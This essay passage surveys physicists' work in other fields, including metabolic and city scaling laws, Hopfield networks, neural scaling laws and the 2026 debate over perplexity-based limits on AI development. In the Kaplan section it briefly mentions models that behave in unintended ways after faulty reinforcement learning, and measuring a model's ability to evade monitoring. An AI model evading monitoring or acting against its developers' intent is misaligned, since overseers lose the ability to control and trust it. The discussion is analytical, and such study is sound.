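where B is metabolic rate and M is mass. This could explain much of the old dispute, because studies of mostly small mammals would find a slope near 2/3 and studies of larger ones a slope near 3/4. *The relationship between body mass and field metabolic rate* reports that Kolokotrones's group, like Savage's, proposed changes to the network theory to fit the curve.

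Fitting a curve to the data does not identify the cause of the scaling any better than fitting a straight line does. *On the thermodynamic origin of metabolic scaling* models metabolic rate as the sum of a term proportional to M, for useful work, and a term proportional to M^(2/3), for lost heat. This sum fits 637 mammals as well as the squared formula does, with one fewer number to adjust. The curve itself is also in some doubt, because *Mass, phylogeny, and temperature are sufficient to explain differences in metabolic scaling* found that a straight line fitted mammals better once the analysis allowed for body temperature and for how closely species are related.

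Biologists have therefore taken up the subject without agreeing on the theory. Ilker, Hinczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Approaches to Metabolic Scaling in Living Systems*, call the explanation of metabolic scaling "one of the great open questions of biology" and describe even the statistical case for Kleiber's law as contested. Theorists are also still deriving the exponent from blood vessels. *The Dynamic Origin of Kleiber's Law* (2026) derives it from pulse waves, and the exponent again depends only on the number of dimensions.

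### Cities as scaled-up versions of one another

Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2007), in *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities*, asked whether large cities are scaled-up small ones, in the way that West's theory treats an elephant as a scaled-up mouse. The group included West and José Lobo, who studied urban economies at Arizona State University, and it drew on earlier work in urban sociology and economics. They fitted the formula

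Y = Y₀ × N^β,

where N is a city's population, Y is a total such as wages or road surface, and β is the exponent. If β is above 1, larger cities have more per person.

| Quantity | Country | Exponent | Difference per person in a city twice as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| New patents | US | 1.27 | +21% |
| Serious crimes | US | 1.16 | +12% |
| Economic output | China | 1.15 | +11% |
| Total wages | US | 1.12 | +9% |
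| Employment | US | 1.01 | +1% |
| Road surface | Germany | 0.83 | −11% |
| Petrol stations | US | 0.77 | −15% |

Bettencourt and colleagues sorted the exponents into three classes. Infrastructure had exponents near 0.8, because larger cities share it among more people. Individual needs such as jobs and housing had exponents near 1. Wealth, invention, crime and disease, which depend on contact between people, had exponents of about 1.1 to 1.3. These classes were less precise than Kleiber's quarter powers, with estimates for economic output alone ranging from 1.13 in Germany to 1.26 in the European Union.

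They also put the formula into an equation for growth. With an exponent above 1, a growing city gains resources faster than people, and its population would become infinite at a finite date. They concluded that a city must produce major innovations at an ever faster rate to avoid stagnation or collapse. Three years later, in *A unified theory of urban living*, Bettencourt and West (2010) wrote that "size is the major determinant of most characteristics of a city".

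### How much size explains

Shalizi (2011), in *Scaling and Hierarchy in Urban Economies*, refitted the output of 366 American metropolitan areas and got an exponent of 1.12, nearly the same as the original group's. The fitted power law explained 96 per cent of the variation in total output. But a city of ten million people would produce far more than a town of 100,000 even if size had no effect on productivity. Shalizi calculated that a power law would still have explained about 94 per cent of the variation if output per person were unrelated to population.

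When Shalizi looked at output per person instead, population explained only 24 per cent of the variation between cities. The power law's typical error for a city was about 26 per cent, compared with 30 per cent from guessing the same figure for every city. A curve that levels off in large cities fitted slightly better than the power law, although the two have very different implications for the growth of a very large city. Large cities do produce more per person on average, but the data don't show that this advantage follows a power law, and a city's population is a poor guide to its output per person.

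Economic geographers already had an explanation for the advantage. A surgeon needs long training and many patients, so surgeons work in places that a large population can reach. Many other specialists do the same, and the most specialised collect in the largest cities. When Shalizi added the shares of four industries (information technology, finance, professional services and company management) to the formula for the 133 cities with complete figures, the effect of population disappeared.

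*The hypothesis of urban scaling* (2013) defends the original programme by arguing that large cities have these industries because they are large, so adjusting for industry removes part of the effect of size. This is a reasonable objection to treating industry as a separate cause. Shalizi had considered it, and thought it implausible that adding people to a city would automatically change its industries. Comparing cities in a single year can't settle which view is right.

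### Where a city ends

A city's population count depends on where people draw its boundary. If the boundary of a large city includes the offices but excludes the suburbs where the staff live, output per resident looks higher than it is.

Arcaute, Hatna and colleagues (2013), in *Constructing cities, deconstructing scaling laws* (published in a journal in 2015), tested how much the choice of city boundaries matters in England and Wales. They started with 8,850 small census areas and joined neighbouring ones whose population density was above a threshold. They then added to each city the areas from which at least a given share of people commuted into it. They varied the two thresholds and the minimum city size to produce more than 20,000 maps.

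Most quantities, including total income, grew roughly in proportion to population on all the maps. According to the 2007 results, income should have grown faster. Where the exponent differed from 1, it changed considerably with the boundaries. For patents it was above 1 when Arcaute and colleagues counted cities of more than 10,000 people, but with a minimum of 50,000 they could no longer rule out an exponent of 1. Some cities of more than 180,000 people had no patents in ten years, while Cambridge had an exceptional number. Having a university or a cluster of technology companies seemed to matter more than size.

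These results come from one country, which London's dominance may make unusual. But the choice of boundary affects results elsewhere too. *How the geometry of cities explains urban scaling laws* (2019) notes that a different boundary can move an exponent from below 1 to above 1. *Population size and centrality effects on NO2 air pollution* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for pollution in European cities.

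### Comparing cities and watching one grow

*Urban Scaling Laws* (2024) argues that urban scaling exponents are consistent enough across countries and periods to suggest a universal process, though it acknowledges that they depend on how city boundaries are drawn. *Superlinear cities, finite limits* (2026) uses the exponents to compare the benefits and drawbacks of city size, and finds that some crimes and diseases rise more slowly with population than wages do.

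A newer criticism, which would apply even if everyone agreed on the boundaries, is that comparing cities at one date may not show how each one grows. *Urban scaling and the dynamics of individual cities* (Marquis and Barthelemy, 2026) followed cities over time and found that in most periods each city's built-up area grew roughly in proportion to its population. A comparison of 19 cities, however, gave an exponent of 0.5 to 0.7 for built-up area. If an exponent of 0.6 described a single city's growth, a city that doubled its population would cover only 1.5 times as much land and so become denser. The exponent was below 1 because the cities had different densities to begin with, and some had changed density at different times.

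The two kinds of exponent differ even more for wages. Across 363 American metropolitan areas, the exponent was about 1.13 in 2006 and changed little between 1969 and 2015. Within individual cities, it averaged between 4 and 5. Wages also rise over time for reasons unrelated to a city's growth, so the larger exponent doesn't isolate the effect of population either. Neither exponent can be used to predict how much richer people will become if their city doubles in size.

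Marquis and Barthelemy think that comparing animal species, unlike comparing cities, reveals a common mechanism, because all bodies have to transport energy and materials. West, Brown and Enquist started from the same idea, but the mammal data still do not fit their version of it.

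## Physicists in machine learning: Hopfield networks and neural scaling laws

Physicists who moved into machine learning, the branch of computing in which programs learn from examples, had an easier subject than those who studied cities. They could build the networks they studied and train another one whenever they needed another data point, whereas nobody can double the size of a city to see what happens to its wages. Their best-known contributions are a model of memory from 1982 and a set of formulas from 2020 that AI companies used to plan much larger models.

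### A memory that works like a magnet

John Hopfield had worked on the physics of solids and then on the chemistry of cells before he turned to the brain. He wanted to explain how a fragment can bring back a whole memory. His example was recovering the full reference of a physics paper from one author's name and the year. (The paper he chose was about the Ising model of a magnet.)

Like McCulloch and Pitts, Hopfield treated a neuron as either on or off, which we can write as s = +1 or −1. Every pair of neurons has a connection of strength w, the same in both directions. To store a pattern, the network strengthens the connection between two neurons that are in the same state and weakens it between two that differ. To recall a pattern, you set the neurons to a rough version of it and then update them one at a time, in random order. Each neuron adds up its inputs,

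hᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼsⱼ,

and switches on if the total is positive or off if it is negative.

Hopfield showed that this process has to stop. He defined an energy, by analogy with the magnet:

E = −½ Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ.

Whenever a neuron changes state, the energy E falls by 2|hᵢ|. The network has a finite number of states, so it must eventually settle in one where no single change would lower E. Stored patterns are states of this kind, and a network that starts from a rough version of a pattern usually settles into the pattern itself.

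Suppose a Hopfield network of five neurons stores the single pattern + + − − +, with every connection either +1 or −1. If it starts from + + − + +, only the fourth neuron is wrong. That neuron's inputs add up to −4, so it switches to −. This lowers the network's energy from −2 to −10 and restores the stored pattern.

### How much it can hold

Storing more patterns makes each one harder to recall. Suppose N neurons hold p random patterns, and the network is in one of them.

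- Each neuron's input contains a signal of size 1 that keeps it in the correct state, if we divide the connection strengths by N.
- The other patterns add random noise with a standard deviation of about √(p/N).
- At p = 0.138N the noise has a standard deviation of 0.37, so it outweighs the signal in about 0.4 per cent of neurons.
- Those neurons switch to the wrong state and disturb the others. Below a critical number of patterns the damage stays small, but above it the errors spread until the memory is lost.

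Hopfield's simulations suggested a limit of about 0.15 patterns per neuron. In 1985 Daniel Amit, Hanoch Gutfreund and Haim Sompolinsky calculated a limit of about 0.138, so 1,000 neurons can hold roughly 138 random patterns. They used methods that physicists had developed for spin glasses, which are magnets where some pairs of atoms, at random, tend to align and others tend to point in opposite directions. Their order parameter was the overlap between the network's state and the stored pattern. About 1.6 per cent of the neurons are wrong just below the limit, and recall fails abruptly just above it. Simulations could have contradicted the predicted limit, but they gave nearly the same value.

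### Neuroscientists' objections and the model's descendants

Neuroscientists pointed out that the model was not much like a brain. When one real neuron connects to another, the connection back may be weaker, stronger or absent. Most real neurons either excite or inhibit the cells they connect to, whereas Hopfield's do both. In his random patterns half the neurons are on, but only a small share of neurons in the cortex are very active at any moment. In 1989 Francis Crick, who by then studied the brain, complained that most neural network models were too unlike real neurons to count as models of them, though his main target was a later type of network.

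Some of these details mattered less than others. Hopfield had already found in simulations that recall still worked, though with more errors, when the connections were not symmetric. Other physicists later showed that a network can store more patterns if only a few neurons are on in each. The idea that a memory is a stable state of a network became standard in neuroscience. In 2015, for example, Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman watched a single patch of activity move around a ring-shaped structure in the fruit fly's brain as the fly turned, and stay in place in the dark when the fly stood still. Theorists had proposed a ring of this kind two decades earlier.

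In computing, the model led to the Boltzmann machine, which David Ackley, Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski published in 1985. Its units switch on or off at random, with probabilities that depend on the energy, and it learns which patterns are likely instead of memorising particular ones. In 2006 a simplified version helped revive interest in networks with many layers. The Hopfield model also resembles part of the transformer, the design behind current language models. In 2020 Hubert Ramsauer and colleagues showed that one step of recall in a modified Hopfield network is the same calculation as attention, the transformer's method of picking out relevant earlier words. Computer scientists had already invented attention without using Hopfield's theory.

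Before Hopfield, Shun'ichi Amari had published a closely related model of memory in 1972, and the physicist William Little had published another in 1974. Hopfield cited Little and explained how his own model differed. The energy function made the subject attractive to physicists because it let them use what they knew about magnets.

Hopfield and Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, which surprised many physicists as well as Hinton, who had trained in psychology and artificial intelligence. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber complained that the committee had overlooked Amari. The astrophysicist Jonathan Pritchard found it hard to see the prizewinning work as a discovery in physics and guessed that the prize had been "hit by AI hype". Others welcomed the prize as recognition that physics includes the study of any large system of interacting parts. The objection that the work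 isn't physics seems weak for Hopfield's model, because physicists calculated its capacity with their own methods. It is stronger for modern AI as a whole, because today's networks learn by backpropagation, which works out how much each connection contributed to an error and owes little to physics.

### From physics departments to AI companies

Hopfield and most of the physicists who followed him worked in universities, but a later group moved into companies. In May 2016 Jared Kaplan, then an assistant professor of physics at Johns Hopkins University, talked with Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy about how to persuade physicists to work on AI, particularly on its risks. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan* (2016) summarises his advice.

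Kaplan expected it to be difficult to recruit physicists to work on AI risk. Some people leave physics for work that more clearly benefits the world, but he doubted that physicists would see working on AI risk as a way to do much good. They had watched people promote research agendas using results that later proved false, so a body of papers and some well-known supporters would not convince them. They might also ask why anyone was recruiting physicists instead of computer scientists.

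One plan was a two-day conference for a couple of dozen junior physicists and five to ten senior ones. Another was to persuade the senior physicists first and have them speak at a second meeting. Kaplan was less sure about grants, because scientists tend to use them to continue their existing work. He thought tens or hundreds of millions of dollars might be enough to change that.

Kaplan worked with OpenAI on the scaling laws and then co-founded Anthropic, where he is now chief science officer. In the interview *Improving AI* (Amodei and Midha, 2023), the investor Anjney Midha said that four of Anthropic's first seven co-founders had physics backgrounds. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, who studied physics before doing graduate work in neuroscience, did not dispute the figure. He said that Anthropic had since hired "a number of" physicists and had statistics showing that this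 worked, but he did not give the statistics or the share of physicists among the early staff.

Amodei's explanation was that some fields, such as biology, have so much accumulated knowledge that newcomers need years to contribute. In a young or fast-moving field, talented generalists can often do better than experts, and long experience may be a disadvantage. He described physicists as a pool of people with a lot of raw talent. That is an argument for hiring clever people, which would apply equally well to mathematicians, and it doesn't show that a physicist's particular habits are useful in AI. The scaling laws are better evidence for that.

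### The scaling laws of 2020

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. If a model always gives that token a probability of one in ten, its loss is ln 10, or about 2.3.

In January 2020 Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, including Amodei, published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained transformers with between about 800 and 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and measured the loss on text the models had not seen. When nothing else was in short supply, the loss followed three power laws:

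loss ∝ (parameters)^(−0.076),

loss ∝ (training tokens)^(−0.095),

loss ∝ (computing power)^(−0.050).

Some of these trends held over more than seven powers of ten. The exponents are small, so ten times the computing power lowers the loss by only about 11 per cent, and halving the loss would take about a million times as much. Within wide limits, the number and width of a model's layers made little difference. Physicists hope for results like this, in which only a few quantities matter.

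Again the newcomers were not quite first. Joel Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu had reported power laws for translation, speech and images in 2017, and Kaplan's group cited them. Kaplan's group added a way to decide how large a model to train with a given amount of computing power.

The formulas also forecast well. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, was more than ten times larger than any earlier neural network. Many people had expected diminishing returns, but *Scaling hypothesis*, an essay from the time, describes how the benefits of scale continued as OpenAI had forecast. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. Few of the power laws in cities or social networks have faced a comparable test.

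### The correction of 2022

For a transformer, the computing power needed for training is roughly

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A company with a fixed budget must therefore choose between a larger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best N grows as C^0.73. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and put the exponent at about 0.5.

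| Increase in computing power | Advice of 2020 | Advice of 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | Model 5.4 times larger, 1.9 times as much text | Model 3.2 times larger, 3.2 times as much text |
| 1,000 times | Model 155 times larger, 6.5 times as much text | Model 32 times larger, 32 times as much text |

One of Hoffmann's three methods makes it easy to see where such an exponent comes from. It assumes that

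loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. If you make the model 1 per cent larger and use 1 per cent less text, the cost stays the same. The second term shrinks by α per cent of itself and the third grows by β per cent of itself. At the best choice these changes cancel, so N^α must be proportional to D^β. Combining this with the formula for C gives

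N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)).

If α and β are equal, the exponent is exactly one half.

Hoffmann's group tested the advice by training Chinchilla with about as much computing power as DeepMind's earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters to Gopher's 280 billion, but was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text instead of 300 billion. It did better on nearly every test, and scored 67.5 per cent to Gopher's 60 on a broad exam of school and professional subjects. By this standard, GPT-3 and other models of its time were much too large for the amount of training text used.

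The 2022 paper also had a mistake. In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI reconstructed the data from its charts and found that the published values of α and β did not fit that data. The published error margins were also so narrow that getting them would have required hundreds of thousands of training runs. The fitting program had stopped too early. With the fit corrected, the third method gives an exponent of about 0.51, which agrees better with the other two methods.

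### Why the first exponent was too high

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which sets how much a model changes at each training step and should fall towards the end of a run. Kaplan's group had used the same schedule length for all its models and recorded losses partway through, when the learning rate was still high. This made short runs look worse than they could have been, and so made extra text look less valuable.

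Later work suggests that this explanation, though reasonable, was not the main one. In 2024 Tomer Porian and colleagues reproduced the higher exponent and then lowered it in stages. They found that the 2020 paper had left out the computation in the network's last layer, had used too long a warm-up at the start of training for small models, and had not adjusted the optimiser's settings for model size. Once they corrected these, they got close to Hoffmann's exponent without changing how the learning rate fell.

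Tim Pearce and Jinyeop Song reached a similar conclusion that year by calculation. Kaplan's group had left the embedding, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers, out of its parameter counts. In a small model with eight layers, 512 numbers per token and a vocabulary of about 50,000, the table has about 26 million parameters and the rest of the network about 25 million. In GPT-3 the table is less than half a per cent of the total. Leaving it out makes small models look about half their true size and hardly affects large ones, so model size seems to grow faster than it does. When Pearce and Song also left the embedding out of Hoffmann's formula, over the range of sizes in the 2020 paper, they got an exponent between 0.74 and 0.78.

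The straight lines of 2020 were real, but their slopes partly reflected how the group had counted parameters and trained its smallest models. The blood-vessel theory had a similar problem, since small mammals pulled the exponent away from the value for an infinitely large animal. But in machine learning, other researchers found the error in little more than two years because they could repeat the experiment. The original group also accepted the correction. In the 2023 interview, Amodei, a co-author of the first paper, gave the square-root rule as the basic logic of scaling.

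Companies no longer follow even that rule closely. It gives the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute, but a smaller model is cheaper to run for millions of users. In 2024 Meta trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 100 times as many tokens per parameter as Hoffmann's group had found best for Chinchilla. The supply of text is also limited. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that training on the same text up to about four times is almost as useful as training on new text, but further repetition helps less and less.

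Nobody has settled why the power laws hold. Kaplan and Utkarsh Sharma proposed in 2020 that the exponent depends on how many dimensions the data effectively has, while others have suggested that a model learns separate skills, starting with those it uses most often. As with market crashes and city sizes, more than one mechanism produces the observed power law.

### Perplexity as a speed limit

The scaling laws predict a model's loss, but people care about what the model can do. This difference began to matter in practice in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist suggested using loss to limit AI development.

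Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so either can be calculated from the other. A model that always gives the right token a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) describes training a language model as training a compressor. The better a program predicts a text, the fewer bits it needs to store it. He believes that most other techniques merely harness the intelligence this process creates, and that developers should therefore compare their models by perplexity.

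He also published OpenAI's own figures, which companies rarely do. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) reports that OpenAI measures them on its internal source code. The log-perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at about 0.68 to 0.70. If these are natural logarithms per token, as is usual, the typical probability a model assigns to the right token rose from 37 to 47 per cent from GPT-3.5 to the mathematics model.

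Under the OpenAI chief scientist's proposal, each laboratory would adopt common limits and promise not to cross one until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) reports that the limits would be based only partly on perplexity. A week later, OpenAI's leaders made a broader case in *People must remain in control of the future* for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

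Safety researchers mostly welcomed the data. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes a staff member at the evaluator METR, speaking personally, who thought perplexity was a much better basis for limits than computing power, because much of the recent progress has come from using computing power more efficiently. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Kaplan replied with an example, repeating a disclosure that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, far fewer than outsiders had estimated.

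But the same blog noted that scores depend on the data and on how a model divides text into tokens, which makes companies hard to compare. It also quoted Toby Ord, who worried that the shape of OpenAI's curve might be an artefact of measurement, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which perplexity. Yudkowsky's point is a serious objection to a limit, because a regulator cannot tell from a smooth loss curve where the danger begins.

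### Kaplan's objections

In return, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed Pachocki's article and called loss "an excellent research tool", but saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

He first objects that loss does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning. In this second stage of training, a model practises tasks such as solving problems or writing code and is adjusted according to how well it does. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (Epoch AI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

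| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit between 0.88 and 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also had nearly the same loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140. Faisal reports that Kaplan concluded a model's loss usually indicates the least it can do but not the most. A limit has to restrict the most a model can do, so this is a strong objection to relying on loss alone. The timing of recent progress also supports this objection. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90 per cent acceleration in its index to April 2024, roughly when companies began to rely more on reinforcement learning.

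Kaplan's second objection is that a company could cheat. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on his article, explains that a developer could, at almost no cost, change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable.

He also expects a limit on the first stage of training to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to make a model behave in ways people don't intend. Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning, and Kaplan cited evidence that faulty ones had contributed to some recent incidents. According to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), Anthropic also warned that companies could use the wait at a limit to find better training methods.

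Kaplan and Pachocki disagree less than some headlines suggested. Pachocki had asked for measurements besides loss, and Kaplan wants to keep loss and add three: a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Kaplan also wants independent auditors inside the companies, since outsiders cannot test unreleased models. But an index of overall ability depends on benchmarks, and Lorica points out that many of those have become obsolete while loss has kept working as a measure of progress. The other two measurements do not yet have an agreed scale on which companies could set a common limit.

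## What the seven cases share and where they differ

Physicists working in other fields could rarely check their work as quickly as those who studied neural scaling laws. Most of the seven cases include both good and bad work, so the answers to the four questions are often mixed.

| Case | Did it make a prediction that could fail? | Did the prediction survive? | Did the host field adopt the work? | Did the newcomers know the literature? |
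|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phage group | Yes | The fluctuation test did; the hope of new laws did not | Yes | Yes, but they neglected biochemistry |
| Rashevsky and the genetic code | Rashevsky rarely; the code theorists yes | The theoretical codes failed; Crick's adaptors survived | Biologists kept the question and the adaptors | Rashevsky and Gamow knew little; Crick knew it well |
| Econophysics | Yes | The square-root law did, the cubic law roughly; crash forecasts mostly did not | Traders yes; economists mostly no | Often not |
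| Complexity science | The sandpile and the lockdown forecast yes; El Farol hardly | In rice but not in sand; the lockdown forecast did | In part | Bak's group often did not; Santa Fe invited economists |
| Social networks | Yes | Short paths did; power laws everywhere did not | Biologists yes; many sociologists objected | Mostly not at first |
| Bodies and cities | Yes | The exponents roughly; the original blood-vessel theory did not | Biologists took up the subject without agreeing on the theory | Yes |
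| Machine learning | Yes | Yes, after a correction | Yes | Mostly |

Nearly every entry in the first column is yes, so untestable theories were not the usual problem. The cases differ more in how soon somebody ran a good test. The comma-free code lasted five years, while the claim that most networks are scale-free lasted almost twenty before anyone checked it on hundreds of networks with proper statistics. By then the claim was in popular books.

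The factor in the last column mattered less than the critics of physicists suggest. West worked with ecologists from the start, but his theory still failed a test by one of his collaborators. Watts and Strogatz cited none of the earlier formal models of small worlds, but their model was still useful. Physicists who didn't know the literature mostly lost time and goodwill.

### Habits that transferred

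Agreeing on a simple system to study worked well in two different fields. Delbrück's group studied seven viruses, and scaling-law researchers studied transformers trained to predict text, so laboratories in each field could check one another's numbers. Researchers on cities, by contrast, had not even agreed on how to draw a city's boundary. But a model system must also resemble the things people want to learn about, and Delbrück's fungus, *Phycomyces*, did not resemble them closely enough.

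Experiments that could decide between hypotheses were even more valuable. The fluctuation test, Brenner's count of neighbouring amino acids and the Tokyo trading records all worked because someone had calculated what each theory predicted about data that could contradict it. Physicists are well trained to do this, though Luria, a doctor, did it just as well.

Physicists also did well when they measured a regularity carefully and did not rush to explain it. A fund can use the square-root law, and a company can plan a training run with a scaling law, although nobody has settled why either holds. But the measurement has to include a comparison with other formulas. The power law for city output seemed to fit the data very well until Shalizi compared it with the assumption that output per person does not depend on city size.

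### Habits that misled

The most common mistake was to infer a mechanism from an exponent. Several mechanisms usually give the same exponent, so the inference is weak even if the measurement is perfect. Researchers made more progress when they asked what else a mechanism implied. For example, Gabaix's theory of price moves gave the right average exponent but the wrong one for individual shares, and preferential attachment implied that the oldest websites would have the most links.

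Universality caused trouble when people extended it by analogy. Physicists can list the features a system must share with a magnet to have the same exponents. Nobody has a similar list for cities, extinctions or friendships, so a resemblance between two graphs is poor evidence that the systems belong to the same universality class. The Tokyo data support universality outside physics, but physicists have to test for it in each case.

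Elegance was a particularly bad guide in biology, as the comma-free code showed. Physicists have some reason to trust it, because many successful physical laws are simple, but evolution keeps whatever works, including the remains of earlier solutions.

These lessons come from the seven cases they are supposed to explain, so they need to be tested on others. Robert May and Michael Levitt provide two, one of which turned out much better than the other.

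### Robert May and the stability of ecosystems

May, a theoretical physicist at the University of Sydney, turned to ecology around 1970. Ecologists such as Charles Elton and Robert MacArthur had argued in the 1950s that communities with more species are more stable. In 1970 Mark Gardner and Ross Ashby got the opposite result from computer experiments on random networks of 4, 7 and 10 variables. May worked out what happens when the number of variables is large.

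In May's model each species, if left alone, returns to its normal population after a disturbance at a rate of 1. Each possible effect of one species on another is present with probability C, called the connectance. Its strength is a random number with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ. With S species, the community is almost certainly stable if

σ√(SC) < 1

and almost certainly unstable if the left side is greater than 1.

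The square root appears because each species responds to about SC others, whose positive and negative effects partly cancel, so their combined strength grows only as √(SC). Once that strength exceeds the species' own tendency to recover, a small disturbance can grow. At a connectance of 10 per cent, σ must be below 0.32 with 100 species and below 0.16 with 400.

Allesina and Tang (2012) describe the result geometrically. Any small disturbance is a mixture of patterns, and each pattern grows or shrinks at its own rate. Plotted on the complex plane, these rates fill a circle centred on −1 with a radius of σ√(SC). The community is stable if the whole circle lies to the left of zero.

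May suggested ways in which real large ecosystems might escape the limit. In Gardner and Ashby's simulations, twelve species with a connectance of 15 per cent were almost never stable, but they were stable 35 per cent of the time if the same number of links joined them into three separate groups of four. May noted that many natural ecosystems seem to have such blocks, quoted the ecologist Ramón Margalef on the strength of interactions in nature, and warned readers to take these points only qualitatively.

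Later work changed the limit a good deal. In May's model, a fox's effect on rabbits is unrelated to the rabbits' effect on the fox, but in reality one is negative and the other positive. In *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems*, Allesina and Tang showed that such pairs are stabilising, while competition and mutual help are destabilising. If the strengths follow a normal distribution, the limit on σ√(SC) is about 2.75 in a network made only of predators and prey, but only about 0.6 in an equal mixture of competition and mutual help. Surprisingly, they also found that adding a realistic food-web structure, or a large share of weak interactions, made predator-prey networks less likely to be stable.

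Jacquet et al. (2016) compared 116 real food webs and found no association between stability and the number of species, connectance or interaction strength. May's criterion therefore fails as a forecast about nature, but it has been very useful as a baseline. Ecologists learned from it that real food webs must differ from random ones, and they have spent decades finding out how.

May's career fits most of the pattern. He started from a dispute that ecologists already cared about, made a precise claim and said how far to trust it. But his career also shows a weakness in the pattern, because ecologists adopted his claim long before anyone had good enough data to test it on this scale. A clear baseline can be worth adopting before it can be tested, provided people don't mistake it for a description of real systems.

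### Michael Levitt's epidemic curves

Levitt took a physics degree, spent his career on computer models of proteins and shared the 2013 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, so he is a less clear example than May of a physicist changing fields. But he approached COVID-19 as a physicist would, by looking for one simple curve that would describe the epidemic everywhere.

In late January 2020 Michael Levitt began dividing each day's death total by the previous day's. In Hubei, the Chinese province where the outbreak began, daily growth fell from 30 per cent to 18 per cent in four days, and he expected the epidemic there to end fairly soon. The Los Angeles Times, quoted in Political Wire's *Nobel laureate predicts quicker coronavirus recovery* (2020), credited him with correctly calculating that China would get through the worst long before many health experts expected. By then he was predicting a similar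 outcome in the United States.

He and two colleagues later settled on the Gompertz curve,

X(t) = N × exp(−e^(−(t−T)/U)),

where X is the total so far, N is the final total, T sets the timing and U sets how quickly growth slows. For the correct N, a plot of −ln(ln(N/X)) against time is a straight line. They tried different values of N and kept the one that gave the straightest line.

Early in an epidemic, a small error in estimating how quickly growth is slowing leads to a large error in the predicted final total. Suppose the total is growing by 0.30 a day on a natural logarithmic scale, and that this rate falls by 5 per cent every day. Future growth then adds up to 0.30/0.05 = 6, so the final total is e⁶, or about 400 times the present one. If the rate falls by 6 per cent a day instead, the final total is only about 150 times the present one. Nobody could tell 5 from 6 per cent in a few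 weeks of patchy data. Levitt's group knew that early estimates swung wildly, and trusted only those that had stopped changing. But a Gompertz curve always levels off, so even a steady estimate cannot predict a second wave.

| Forecast | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| March 2020, Israel | He would be surprised by 10 deaths | More than 8,000 by November 2021 |
| June 2020, Brazil | 98,000 deaths in all | More than 190,000 by the end of 2020 |
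| July 2020, US | "Done in 4 weeks", with fewer than 170,000 deaths | 177,312 deaths by 25 August, and eventually over a million |

Levitt's American forecast, made on 25 July, looks respectable if judged only by its number. On the day he had named, the count in Patient Care Online's *COVID-19 Update* (2020) was about 4 per cent above his limit. Professional forecasters expected a similar number. Two days before his forecast, the *Coronavirus disease 2019 (COVID-19)* (2020) page from the CDC, the US public health agency, combined 26 national forecasts into a range of 160,000 to 175,000 deaths by 15 August. Unlike Levitt, the forecasters did not say that the epidemic would then be over. In late November, the CDC's *COVID-19 Forecasts* (2020) gave a range of 303,000 to 329,000 deaths by 26 December, nearly twice Levitt's limit, and the count ended near the top of that range.

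Levitt had defined "over" as the point when deaths from all causes returned to normal. He told the British website UnHerd that deaths were still about 5,000 a week above normal, that the forecast had "fared less well than I hoped" and that he should have given a range. But a range would not have fixed the main error. In the same interview he said he did not expect a substantial winter wave.

In Times Higher Education's *‘No regrets’ over Covid scepticism, says Nobelist Michael Levitt* (2023), Levitt argued that his view would prove much closer to what happened than the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson's. Ferguson's group had warned of 2.2 million deaths, but that figure assumed nobody took any preventive action, so it is unfair to compare it with what happened after lockdowns and vaccines.

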